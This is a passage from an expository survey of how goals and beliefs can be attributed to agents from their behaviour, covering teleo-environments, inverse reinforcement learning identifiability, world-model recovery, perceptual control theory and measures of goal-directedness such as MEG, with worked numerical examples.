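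The beliefs that fit the agent's choice come from a different update, which also conditions on success not having occurred at the first step. Given no success, the agent must be in Y. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering, because what the agent values affects how its attributed beliefs change (filtering is the statistical term for tracking a changing situation by updating at each step). The agent never observes the success mark, and in this example success probably did occur, but the agent behaves as if it had learned that it failed. Similarly, someone who can't remember posting a ballot paper might request a new one even though they probably sent the first.

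McGregor and colleagues prove that this rule always works for agents with unlimited memory. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any history that the two can produce together without a success, the rest of the policy is optimal for the teleo-environment updated on that history and on the lack of success. The proof resembles the reasoning behind backward recursion. Suppose that after some action and observation, a different continuation would do better in the updated environment. A new policy could then copy the old one everywhere except after that action and observation, where it would switch to the better continuation. Its overall probability of success would be higher by the improvement multiplied by the probability of reaching that point without success, so the old policy would not have been optimal.

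Ordinary updating can fail even when the teleo-environment singles out one policy. In another of their examples, each step brings success with probability 3/4, provided that the agent has output 0 at every step before its first success and 1 at every step after it. An agent that always outputs 0 is certain to succeed at least once, and no other policy is. After one step, ordinary updating gives a probability of 3/4 that success has already occurred and that 1 is now required. On those beliefs, carrying on with 0 would succeed from then on with probability

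1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 13/16,

and switching to 1 with probability

1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1 = 15/16.

The optimal agent carries on with 0, so these can't be the beliefs that explain its behaviour.

Another option is to keep Bayes' rule as it is and change the teleo-environment. McGregor and colleagues define a truncated version that gives the same observations but removes every success mark after the first. Since only the first success counted anyway, each policy keeps its probability of succeeding, and the same policies are optimal.

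In the truncated example, no further success is possible in X. Ordinary updating still gives X a probability of 0.9, but A now has no chance of success and B has a 0.1 chance, so the agent correctly chooses B. The heater's converted goal needs no truncation because success can occur only at the last step.

The agent's choice of B therefore fits two accounts of its state of mind. It may be convinced that it is in Y, or it may think it is very probably in X and has nothing left to gain there. The initial beliefs in both accounts make the same policies optimal, and both accounts remain permissible at every later step, so we could not tell them apart from any record of the agent's actions.

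### An agent that cannot remember

Real systems have limited memory and computing power, so they may be unable to follow the best overall policy. McGregor and colleagues represent such a limit as a restricted set of policies, and call a policy optimal within that set if no other policy in it does better. Some of the earlier results fail for some restricted sets, as in Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver problem (1997).

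In McGregor and colleagues' version of the absent-minded driver problem, a motorway has infinitely many identical-looking exits, and the driver wants to leave at the second. A driver who could count exits would always succeed, but this one has no memory and can't tell whether any exits have gone by. The driver can therefore only continue at each exit with some fixed probability p and leave with probability 1 − p. Success requires continuing once and then leaving, so its probability is p × (1 − p).

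| Probability of continuing, p | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 |

Tossing a fair coin at every exit is the only optimal policy in the set. The earlier argument doesn't apply, because it relied on a random policy being a mixture of others that the agent could have followed. As with the controller that couldn't tell step 1 from step 2, picking one of the two deterministic rules at random at the start can't replace a new toss at every exit.

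The rule for updating beliefs also fails. Suppose the driver has passed the first exit. Under the updated beliefs, the driver should be certain to leave at the next exit, but the absent-minded driver still tosses a coin and succeeds half the time. A memoryless driver that leaves at each exit with probability 0.99 would rarely pass the first exit, but if it did, it would then succeed with probability 0.99. The coin-tosser's behaviour is therefore no longer optimal for the updated beliefs, even among drivers without memory.

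The proof for unlimited agents relies on improving the policy after one particular history without changing it after any other. A driver with no memory can't make that kind of change, because leaving more often at the second exit means leaving more often at the first. McGregor and colleagues show that the updating rule holds for any set of policies in which such changes are always possible, such as the set of all deterministic policies. Having a little memory isn't enough. They also describe machines limited to one memory state fewer than the task requires. The best such machine has to use one state for its opening move, which leaves too few to play the rest perfectly.

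An observer can still describe the coin-tossing driver as wanting to leave at the second exit, since its policy is the best available to it. But under this rule the observer can't describe the driver as updating its beliefs about its position as it travels, which seems right for a driver that forgets each exit as soon as it has passed it.

### Choosing among the attributions

A deterministic policy usually fits many teleo-environments, and these can have little in common, whereas Savage's theorem leaves open only the zero point and unit of utility. For example, the heater's policy is the only optimal one for the teleo-environment about warmth and fuel, and also for the one in which any departure from the policy's table makes success impossible. McGregor and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because it fits the view that taking the intentional stance is a choice and can be done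 in different ways.

They also acknowledge that their framework determines which attributions are consistent with a policy, but gives no way to say that one is better or more natural than another. This leaves out Dennett's view that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others, and that for the former it is also more productive than the physical stance. They doubt that it would often be fruitful to explain a real agent's behaviour by a belief that it must act exactly as it does or fail.

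This is a serious gap if the aim is to explain behaviour. To write down the punishing environment, the observer must already know the whole policy, so the attribution can't predict anything that isn't already in the policy. By contrast, an observer who knew the room and the goal of warmth at a moderate price could work out the heater's whole table without seeing it, and could guess what the controller's designer would have it do in a draughtier room. One remedy would be to rank attributions by how well they predict behaviour. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the answer may lie in bounded rationality, but they have only begun to work on it.

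McGregor and colleagues illustrate another limit with a biscuit jar. A person can believe that it holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, even though the two claims describe the same state of affairs. A teleo-environment represents only the state of affairs. Attributing one to an agent means saying that the agent acts consistently with certain beliefs, whether or not it thinks or reasons about them. A slow or mistaken response might reveal the form in which a person holds a belief, but they expect that modelling this would take considerable additional machinery.

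### Taylor's objections and goals that do not exist

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, had already criticised the cyberneticians' 1943 definition as too broad. If behaviour is any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, then a static object surrounded by moving ones is behaving. This is correct, but it is only a limited problem for the definition. A static object supplies none of the energy for the changes around it, so its behaviour would count as passive under the 1943 scheme, and never as purposeful.

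Taylor's remark about the "correlation" that an object must reach with its goal is a deeper objection. He observed that the essay uses the word only once and never defines it, so he took it in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. On that reading, an unguided torpedo that runs out of fuel has also reached a goal, because it is active and comes to a final condition in which it lies at a definite distance from the nearest ship. The definition needs some way to determine which relationships count as goals, and the essay leaves this to whoever interprets the behaviour.

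Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied in the same journal with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They said he had criticised their criteria for purpose, definition of behaviour, distinction between the vague and the general, use of "correlation" and claim that a system may reach a final condition. They also complained that he had offered no account of purpose of his own. That is true of his essay, but a critic can show that a definition admits too much without having a better one.

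Seventy-five years later, the theorem on deterministic policies made precise the objection that the 1943 definition of purposeful behaviour is too broad. If an observer may attribute any goal and any beliefs about the environment to a system, the definition excludes nothing.

The 1943 definition also excludes some purposeful behaviour, such as a search for something that isn't there. Somebody who looks for a lost key in two boxes is plainly acting with a purpose, even if the key fell down a drain last week. But the definition requires a final condition in which the searcher stands in a definite relation to the goal, and there is no key in either box for the searcher to reach. Rosenblueth and colleagues also held that attaining a goal requires some signals from the goal, at some time, to direct the behaviour. The searcher can get signals from the boxes but not from a key that isn't in them.

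A teleo-environment covers this case because the key only has to exist in the environment that the searcher believes in. Suppose we attribute to the searcher a probability of 0.5 that the key is in the left box, 0.4 that it is in the right box and 0.1 that it is in neither. Success means opening the box that holds the key. Opening both boxes succeeds with probability 0.9, while opening the left one twice succeeds with probability 0.5, so a searcher who tries left and then right is acting optimally. After finding the left box empty, the searcher should give the right box a probability of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If the right box is also empty, success is impossible, and the attributed goal no longer favours any action over another.

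This answers the objection by making the goal part of the interpretation, as the definition's phrase "may be interpreted" already partly did. It does not support the essay's other idea, that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. The searcher's policy also fits other goals, such as having opened both boxes.

Two agents searching for different things that don't exist can have identical histories but different policies, because a policy also covers how an agent would respond to observations it never receives. Suppose two explorers cross the same jungle by the same route, one looking for a lost city and the other for a gold mine, and the jungle contains neither. The first would stop on reaching ruins and walk past gold, and the second would do the reverse. An experimenter could tell them apart by building a fake ruin across the path. Even then, an explorer who stops at the ruin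 might be looking for gold, and stop because they believe that people who build a city dig up all the gold nearby.

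## What varying the goal or the environment reveals

Many combinations of goal and belief lead to the same policy in one task, but fewer of them still lead to matching policies when the task changes. An observer can therefore rule out some explanations that fit the original policy by changing the goal or the environment and seeing how the agent's policy changes.

A controller carried into another room follows the same table there, so the move alone does not produce a second policy. The observer learns something new only if the controller, or whoever programs it, takes the new room into account. We could also combine the resulting tables into one larger policy whose first observation identifies the room or the goal. The extra information then comes from knowing what that observation means.

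### What Savage's theorem needs

Savage's theorem, described earlier, recovers both a person's beliefs and their utility function, but only if we know their preference between every pair of acts and those preferences satisfy his postulates.

Somebody's choices between bets can reveal how likely they think an event is. Suppose we offer them a choice between £10 if it rains tomorrow and £10 if they draw a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, k of which are red. If they prefer the bet on rain for every k up to 30 and the urn from 31 upwards, they think rain is about 30 per cent likely. We don't need to know how much they like money, because the prize is the same in both bets.

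This assumes that £10 is worth as much on a wet day as on a dry one. Savage's postulates require the person to rank any two fixed prizes the same way whatever the weather, but how much more one prize is worth than the other can still depend on the weather. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.25 and values £10 three times as much on a wet day is indifferent between betting on rain and betting against it, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.5 and values £10 equally on both days is also indifferent. A difference in beliefs can therefore be offset by a difference in utilities, which is also why the heater's goal was left open.

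An example in *State-Dependent Utilities* uses two currencies, with the exchange rate as the uncertain state. Suppose 100 yen will be worth either 1 dollar or 50 cents, and a trader is indifferent between receiving a dollar in the first case and a dollar in the second. If we treat the dollar as having constant value, the trader thinks the two cases are equally likely. But a dollar is worth 100 yen in the first case and 200 yen in the second, so if we treat the yen as having constant value, the trader must think the first case is twice as likely, with probability 2/3. Both accounts fit every choice the trader makes, and only one fits once we decide which currency has constant value.

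The same work proves that one can recover a unique utility without assuming that any prize has constant value. Doing so requires a new, hypothetical kind of act, in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state of the world. A person can say which of two such acts they would prefer, but nobody can actually let them choose between exchange rates.

A policy tells us far less about preferences than a ranking of all Savage's acts would. In the two-step heater example, the first reading may depend on the first action and the second reading on both actions, so there are 2^2 × 2^4 = 64 deterministic rooms. A Savage act assigns one of the 16 complete histories to each room, so there are 16^64 acts, or about 10^77. The controller can perform only 8 of them, and its policy shows only that one of those 8 is at least as good as the other seven. According to *realism and representations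 in decision theory*, Savage's theorem also requires infinitely many states, although similar results exist for finite sets.

### The same goal in several rooms

An observer who knows each room and assumes that the agent knows it too has an easier task, because only the reward is unknown. If the heater's goal was a warm second reading minus a penalty c for each use of heat, its policy in the original room showed that c was between 0.1 and 0.5. Controllers with penalties of 0.2 and 0.4 had identical tables there.

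The two controllers behave differently in a draughtier room. Suppose that heating after a cold reading now gives a warm one with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9, while staying off still gives one with probability 0.4. Heating then adds 0.3 to the chance of warmth, so the controller with a heating penalty of 0.2 heats after a cold reading and the one with a penalty of 0.4 stays off. Seeing either action halves the range of possible penalties. If the observer can keep choosing rooms that split the remaining range in half, ten rooms reduce its width from 0.4 to about 0.0004.

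In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) prove that an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible, using a logarithmic number of environments.

Some ambiguity remains however many environments the experimenter tries. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, since they differ only in their zero point and unit. Amin and Singh call this "representational unidentifiability" and consider it superficial. They use "experimental unidentifiability" for ambiguity that trying another environment can remove. A constant reward fits any behaviour in every environment, so they require a method to find the agent's reward only when it is not constant.

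In practice, experimenters cannot build every environment. A psychologist studying a mouse can rearrange the maze in only so many ways. Amin and Singh show that when the available environments are limited, greedily picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

The conclusions still depend heavily on the two assumptions about the heater. A controller with no information about the draught will go on heating whether its price is 0.2 or 0.4. The experiments also can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair, which behaves the same as the original in every room, so they narrow down the reward only if we assume a particular planner.

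Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. They prove that, for a policy π and any function v of the state, exactly one reward gives the agent that policy and makes v(s) the value of each state s:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

The observer knows the transition probabilities T, the discount factor γ and λ, which sets the size of the bonus. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The n missing numbers are the values v(s).

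Cao and colleagues show that a second policy for the same reward determines that reward up to an added constant, if the policy comes from a different discount factor or a sufficiently different environment. Take an agent that can have a reward of x now or a reward of y one step later, with no other rewards and λ equal to 1. The logarithm of its odds of taking x is x − γy. If γ is 0.5 and it takes x half the time, then x − 0.5y = 0, which fits rewards of 1 and 2, but also 2 and 4. If it takes x with probability 0.31 when γ is 0.9, then x − 0.9y = −0.8, and only x = 1 and y = 2 satisfy both equations. Changing a discount factor is easy in a program but hard in an animal, so it is usually more practical to observe the agent in a second environment.

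The extra data matter when the observer wants to predict what the agent will do in a changed environment. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who warned that people's decision rules change when government policy does.

### Recovering the environment from many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reverse the problem. Their observer sets the agent's goal and infers the environment from how the agent acts. The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which maps the history and a stated goal to an action.

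They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and that the agent can see the current state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, these probabilities stay fixed over time, and the agent can reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of conditions, each of which the agent must meet immediately, at the next step or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence.

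The agent can be suboptimal, but for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible, where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent acts deterministically.

To apply the method to the heater, suppose that it runs indefinitely and that heating from cold gives a warm reading with probability 0.9. The observer doesn't know this probability. The observer sets an either-or goal about ten attempts to heat the room from cold. The controller wins if it starts with "heat" and at most k attempts succeed, or if it starts with "off" and more than k succeed. It must let the room cool between attempts but can't influence how they turn out, so its first action is a bet on whether more than k will succeed.

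| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | off |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | off |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | heat |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | heat |

As with the urn, the observer varies the odds, this time by raising k until the first action changes. It changes at k = 9, which gives an estimate of 9/10. An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong k, but only where the two bets are fairly close. With δ at 0.2, this controller must still switch at 9, because 0.35 is less than 0.8 × 0.65, but with δ at 0.5 it may wait until 10.

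For N attempts, which require a goal of depth 2N + 1, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate of a transition probability p is wrong by at most

√[p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ))].

With p at 0.9 and an optimal agent, the error bound is 0.095 for ten attempts and 0.0095 for a thousand. If the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the bound for a thousand attempts is still only 0.03. So even a poor agent's policy contains an accurate account of the environment, if the agent meets that standard on long enough goals. Rare outcomes are an exception. If p is 0.001, the possible error after a thousand attempts is 0.001, as large as the probability itself.

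An agent that looks only one step ahead reveals much less. If the goal is a warm reading at the next step, an optimal controller in a cold room heats because the chance of warmth is 0.9 with heating and 0.4 without. It would do the same if the chances were 0.5 and 0.4. Richens and colleagues prove that no set of choices for one-step goals puts any limit on a single transition probability. Their proof considers environments in which all actions have the same effects. Every action is then optimal for every one-step goal, so any choices are consistent with such an environment, whatever those effects are. The choices still show comparisons, such as that heating is at least as likely as staying off to bring warmth. Longer goals yield numbers because the observer can compare an unknown probability with a count they choose.

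Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps and then queried them with goals of different depths.

| Training steps | Average error, depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

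At every training length and depth, the agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem gave no guarantee about these agents, yet the estimates were still fairly accurate. However, the agents planned with an explicit model that they had learned from the random steps. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can extract such a model from the policy alone, but not that an agent designed without a model acquires one. The errors hardly fall beyond depth 100, probably because most of the remaining error comes from the agents' own models.

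*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. The limit arises because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between two exclusive bets always has at least half the best chance of winning, but its choices reveal nothing. The paper also simplifies the goals for deterministic agents to a choice between r successes in a row and s failures in a row, which makes the error shrink faster as the goals get longer.

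### Whether the recovered model is a belief

Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy contains the information needed to simulate the environment. They do not claim that the agent uses this information to plan, or anything deeper about what it knows. A table would also pass the test if an engineer who knew the room had worked out every answer in advance and stored it there.

Beliefs can also be false, but the theorem assumes that the agent does well in the real environment, so the recovered model must be roughly true. Suppose a controller switches its bet at k = 6. When k is 7, it starts with "heat", which wins only 7 per cent of the time, so it fails the competence requirement and the theorem doesn't apply. We would still naturally say that it believes the chance of success is about 0.6. Richens and colleagues allow for false beliefs by assuming instead that the agent does nearly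 as well as possible according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, with the same error bound. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, which the original was supposed to establish.

Either way, the observer must assume that the agent understands the goal as stated. A controller that expected heating to fail nine times in ten, but took "succeed" in its instructions to mean "fail", would make the same bets. Fixing the goal from outside prevents a change in the assumed desires from offsetting a change in the assumed beliefs only if the agent adopts that goal.

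One reason to call the result a belief is that a single number explains many choices. If estimates from different families of goals agreed on 0.9, an observer could use that number to predict what the controller would do for a goal it had never received. If some goals gave 0.9 and others 0.6, no single expectation about the room would fit all its choices. Even a real model would not make an agent fully predictable. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a world model guides the agent and derive bounds on how it will behave in a new environment. They describe these bounds as a theoretical limit on prediction from behaviour alone.

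Cifuentes shows that the theorem holds even when the agent receives only partial observations, or the same observation in every state. After placing its bet, such an agent can act at random until enough attempts have occurred, since the goal sets no time limit. It can therefore achieve a goal without knowing that it has, because the goals refer to the real states. If they referred only to observations, an agent could be optimal without its policy reflecting the underlying states. What an observer can recover from the policy therefore depends partly on whether the observer defines the goals in terms of states or observations.

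### Finding what a system holds steady

Experimenters can rarely give an animal or a thermostat a goal, but Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, offers a way to look for the goals it already has. He argues that a control system controls what it senses, varying its output to cancel disturbances to that input. To test whether a system controls some quantity, an experimenter works out how far a disturbance would move the quantity if the system did nothing, and then applies the disturbance. If the quantity barely changes because the system's output has compensated, the system is controlling it. Powers calls the value it maintains the reference, or purpose.

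An animal gets one food pellet for every n presses of a lever. If it presses to maintain a rate of 2 pellets a minute, it should press 20 times a minute when n is 10 and 40 times when n is 20. If the experimenter adds 1 free pellet a minute while n is 10, pressing should fall to 10 times a minute, and with 2 free pellets it should stop. An animal that simply liked pressing would keep pressing despite the free pellets. Powers reports that published observations agree with the predictions for an animal that maintains its food rate.

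The same reasoning led him to distrust ordinary input-output experiments. Suppose a heater supplies 30 units of heat for each degree the room is below 20 degrees, and each unit warms the room by one degree. (In his tracking experiments, people typically opposed disturbances at least this strongly.) The room settles at 19.68 degrees if it would be at 10 without heating, and at 19.35 if it would be at 0, while the heat supplied doubles from 9.7 units to 19.4. An experimenter who plots heat against the outdoor temperature finds a straight line and may take its slope to be a property of the heater.

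| Extra heat for each degree colder outside | Heater supplies 30 units per degree of shortfall | Heater supplies 60 units |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit warms the room by 1 degree | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Each unit warms the room by half a degree | 1.88 | 1.94 |

Making the heater twice as responsive hardly changes the slope, but changing the room nearly doubles it. Powers calls this the behavioural illusion, because the experimenter has measured the surroundings and attributed the result to the system. He gives the example of a bird that turns its head to follow a bug. The bird tracks the bug accurately because turning its head has a precise effect on the image in its eye, and the accuracy of the tracking reveals almost nothing about the bird's nervous system.

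In the example, the thermostat's output is always exactly 30 times the shortfall, so *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (Yin, 2013) goes too far in arguing that nobody can find a function from a thermostat's input to its output. Yin's reason is that the room temperature is nearly constant while the heating bill varies widely. The relationship could still be hard to detect, because when it gets ten degrees colder outside, the shortfall grows by only a third of a degree, and a measurement error of that size would hide it.

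A full policy avoids the illusion because it contains the response to each reading, whatever produced the reading. If an experimenter replaces the sensor's reading with 19 degrees, the first heater supplies 30 units and the more responsive one supplies 60, so the difference that was almost invisible in the closed loop becomes obvious. Records of normal operation leave out most of the policy, because a good controller prevents most of the possible readings from occurring. The experiment may be impossible with living things, and Powers doubts that anyone can normally stop an organism's actions from affecting what it senses.

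Powers also objects to analysing a loop as a sequence of separate turns. If the heater responded fully at each step and the room then adjusted fully, each error would be 30 times as large as the last and in the opposite direction. He therefore lets the output move only a fraction of the way towards its new value at each step. In this example, any fraction below 2/31 makes the errors shrink towards zero. A policy can represent such a heater because the action it chooses can depend on the previous action as well as the latest reading.

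The policy still does not show which quantity the heater holds steady, because that also depends on how its output affects the room. The earlier case of the controller miswired to a cooling unit illustrates this.

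## Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

Every policy fits some goal, so an observer needs a stricter test than fit. One option is to measure how much better the observer can predict a system by attributing a goal to it. In *True Believers*, Dennett bases the intentional stance on this kind of predictive gain. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by assuming it wants to, but we can make the same prediction from physics, so attributing a goal to the lectern doesn't improve the prediction.

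Dennett considers belief objective but holds that we can confirm it "only by an assessment of the success of that strategy", meaning the intentional stance (quoted in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*). His position borrows from two views of belief. On one, having a particular belief is like having a virus, a fact about a person's insides that observers can often guess, and on the other, it is like having style or talent.

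How much attributing a goal improves prediction depends on what the observer could predict without it. A Martian who could calculate the path of every particle would predict people perfectly from physics, and would seem not to need the idea of beliefs. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage that answers this objection by arguing that patterns in human affairs survive countless physical accidents, so an ordinary person's correct prediction would look inexplicable to anyone who lacked the intentional stance.

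*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with reading it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, without comparing stances. The test requires a model of the system's internal states, so an observer who has only the policy cannot use it.

### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that gives its outputs for each history, and an "agent" by a goal from which the observer works out its actions. Both descriptions give a policy, and they differ only in how the observer derives it.

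Three of Dennett's examples compare explaining behaviour by a goal with explaining it by a mechanism. Newton's laws explain the curve a falling stone follows, but "it wants to reach the ground" does not. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plays well even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

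To run the calculation, the observer gives each possible device d a prior weight w_d and averages the probabilities that the devices assign to the recorded actions, given the observations:

M_d = Σ_d w_d × d(actions | observations).

The observer then does the same for the possible goals u:

M_g = Σ_u w_u × π_u(actions | observations).

Here π_u is the policy of an agent that pursues u and slips at a constant rate ε. The observer does not know ε, so π_u averages over all values from 0 to 1. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

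P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Suppose the heater makes ten choices after cold readings and ten after warm ones, and it always heats after cold and stays off after warm. A device here is any rule that has one probability of heating after cold and another after warm, and we treat every pair of values as equally likely beforehand. The average probability of heating all ten times after cold is then 1/11, as is that of staying off all ten times after warm, so M_d = 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121.

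The agent mixture gives equal weight to two goals. The first is warmth at a moderate fuel price, under which all 20 choices are best. The second is saving fuel, under which only the ten "off" choices are best. The record has a probability of 1/21 under the first goal, which is the average of (1 − ε)^20, and about one in four million under the second. M_g is therefore about 1/42, and the probability that the heater is an agent is 121/163, or 0.74.

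That figure depends heavily on the set-up:

| Candidate goals | Choices observed | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.74 |
| 20, of which 19 predict badly | 20 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.96 |

Adding goals that fit badly lowers the probability because they take weight away from the one that fits. The rise with 200 choices occurs because the devices have a separate error rate for each reading while the agents have a single one, so the device mixture spreads its probability more widely. If the devices also had a single error rate, the odds would stay nearly constant however long we watched.

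### Six paths on a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested the method by moving a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle responds to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. This gives 24 situations and 4^24, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules. Described as an agent, the triangle has the goal of reaching one of the four balloons.

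The next table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability under both mixtures. A lower value means a better prediction. A difference of 6.85, as for the magenta balloon, means that one mixture gives the path about 940 times the probability that the other does.

| Path | Device cost | Agent cost | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
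| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning at every wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Changing target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

Most of these verdicts match what a person would say, but several depend on choices about what to include. The agent cost of 30.3 for changing target comes from a version in which agents may switch goals, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Without switching, the cost is 92.1 and the same path counts as a device's. The list of goals did not include avoiding walls, though Orseau and colleagues mention that one might be tempted to say the triangle that turns at walls "wants to avoid walls". The two descriptions also use different information, because an agent's best move depends on its position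 in the grid, which the device rules ignore.

The calculation also compares only the two mixtures, so it can favour one even when both predict poorly. On the random path, the device mixture had the smaller loss, but both mixtures did worse than guessing each move with probability 1/4, which would give a loss of 138.6.

### How the priors decide the result

With only four goals to choose from, nobody could tailor a goal to a path. In a general version of the method, Orseau and colleagues allow every computable device and goal, and weight each n-bit description by 2^−n. The theorem on deterministic policies then becomes a challenge for the method, because for every such policy there is a goal that predicts it perfectly.

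However, a goal can fit behaviour perfectly without improving prediction. A heater can reach 1,023 rows of its table in ten steps, so it has 2^1023 distinct deterministic behaviours, each with a goal that fits only that behaviour. If all these goals have equal weight, any record of ten actions has probability 2^−10, the same as under fair coin tosses, because that is the fraction of the goals that agree with it. A goal improves prediction only if the observer gives it more weight than the other goals before seeing the behaviour, for instance because its description is short.

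The theorem therefore shows that the method's results depend on the priors, not that the method is wrong. One of the computable devices is an interpreter, a program that takes a goal and works out the actions. Any agent can thus be described as a device by adding the interpreter's fixed length to the agent's description, which limits the odds in favour of agents. If the interpreter takes 100 bits, those odds can never exceed 2^100 to 1. Likewise, a goal that rewards copying a given device takes only slightly more bits to describe than the device itself, so the odds in favour of devices are also limited. Both limits depend on the programming language.

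One way to weaken the first ceiling is a prior that also penalises computing time, since planning is slow. But this penalty doesn't count the planning in an agent description, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by giving an n-bit goal the weight 2^−2n instead of 2^−n, which reduces the weight of a 30-bit goal about a billionfold. They offer doubling the exponent only as an example, and another factor would move the line between agents and devices. They call the resulting probability subjective and say that it includes the observer's biases and background knowledge.

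### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which scores how well a given utility function predicts a policy, compared with random guessing instead of with devices. MEG allows for any level of competence, so an agent need not be optimal to score above zero.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse observes where the cheese is, then goes left or right. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not, so its expected utility can be anything from −1 to 1. For each level of expected utility, they take the policy that achieves it with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one. Choosing this policy assumes nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does.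 At an expected utility of 0.6, for instance, the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever end the cheese is at.

Together these policies form the maximum-entropy policy set. For an agent that can observe the state of its environment, they are noisily rational policies like those used to infer rewards, with the rationality parameter β now running from minus infinity to plus infinity. The score of a policy π is the gain achieved by the best predictor in the set:

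MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π Σ_t [log π′(a_t | h_t) − log(1/k)].

Here k is the number of available actions, and E_π is the average over the histories that π produces. The best predictor is the one with the same expected utility as π. A program can find it by raising β when π's expected utility is higher than the predictor's and lowering β when π's is lower.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best predictor then also uses 0.8, and its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. Other mice score as follows:

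| What the mouse does | MEG for the cheese |
|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes towards it with probability 0.8 | 0.19 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 |
| Always goes left, wherever the cheese is | 0 |
| Goes towards it with probability 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Always goes away from it | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but assuming that it wants cheese, however strongly, predicts its movements no better than a coin toss. MEG avoids goals that would fit any behaviour by restricting which variables the utility may depend on. If the utility could depend on the movement itself, this mouse would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so the result depends on which variables the observer selects.

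A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because a negative β predicts the avoider's behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that the measure shows how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident. They add that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than random. This would distinguish the two mice, but it would not resolve the ambiguity of Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair.

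Multiplying the utility by a constant does not change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. With β fixed at 1, a mouse that always finds the cheese would get an average log-probability of −0.13 under the original utility and −0.018 under twice that utility, although both represent the same preferences. The score grows with the number of decisions. Its maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two actions and about 13.9 for twenty such choices, so comparing scores across tasks of different lengths can mislead.

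This measure also differs from Dennett's comparison because its baseline is guessing, not prediction from the physical stance. A toy with a sensor that turns it towards the cheese therefore scores 0.69, the same as the mouse, even if a one-line mechanical rule predicts its behaviour perfectly.

### When the utility function is unknown

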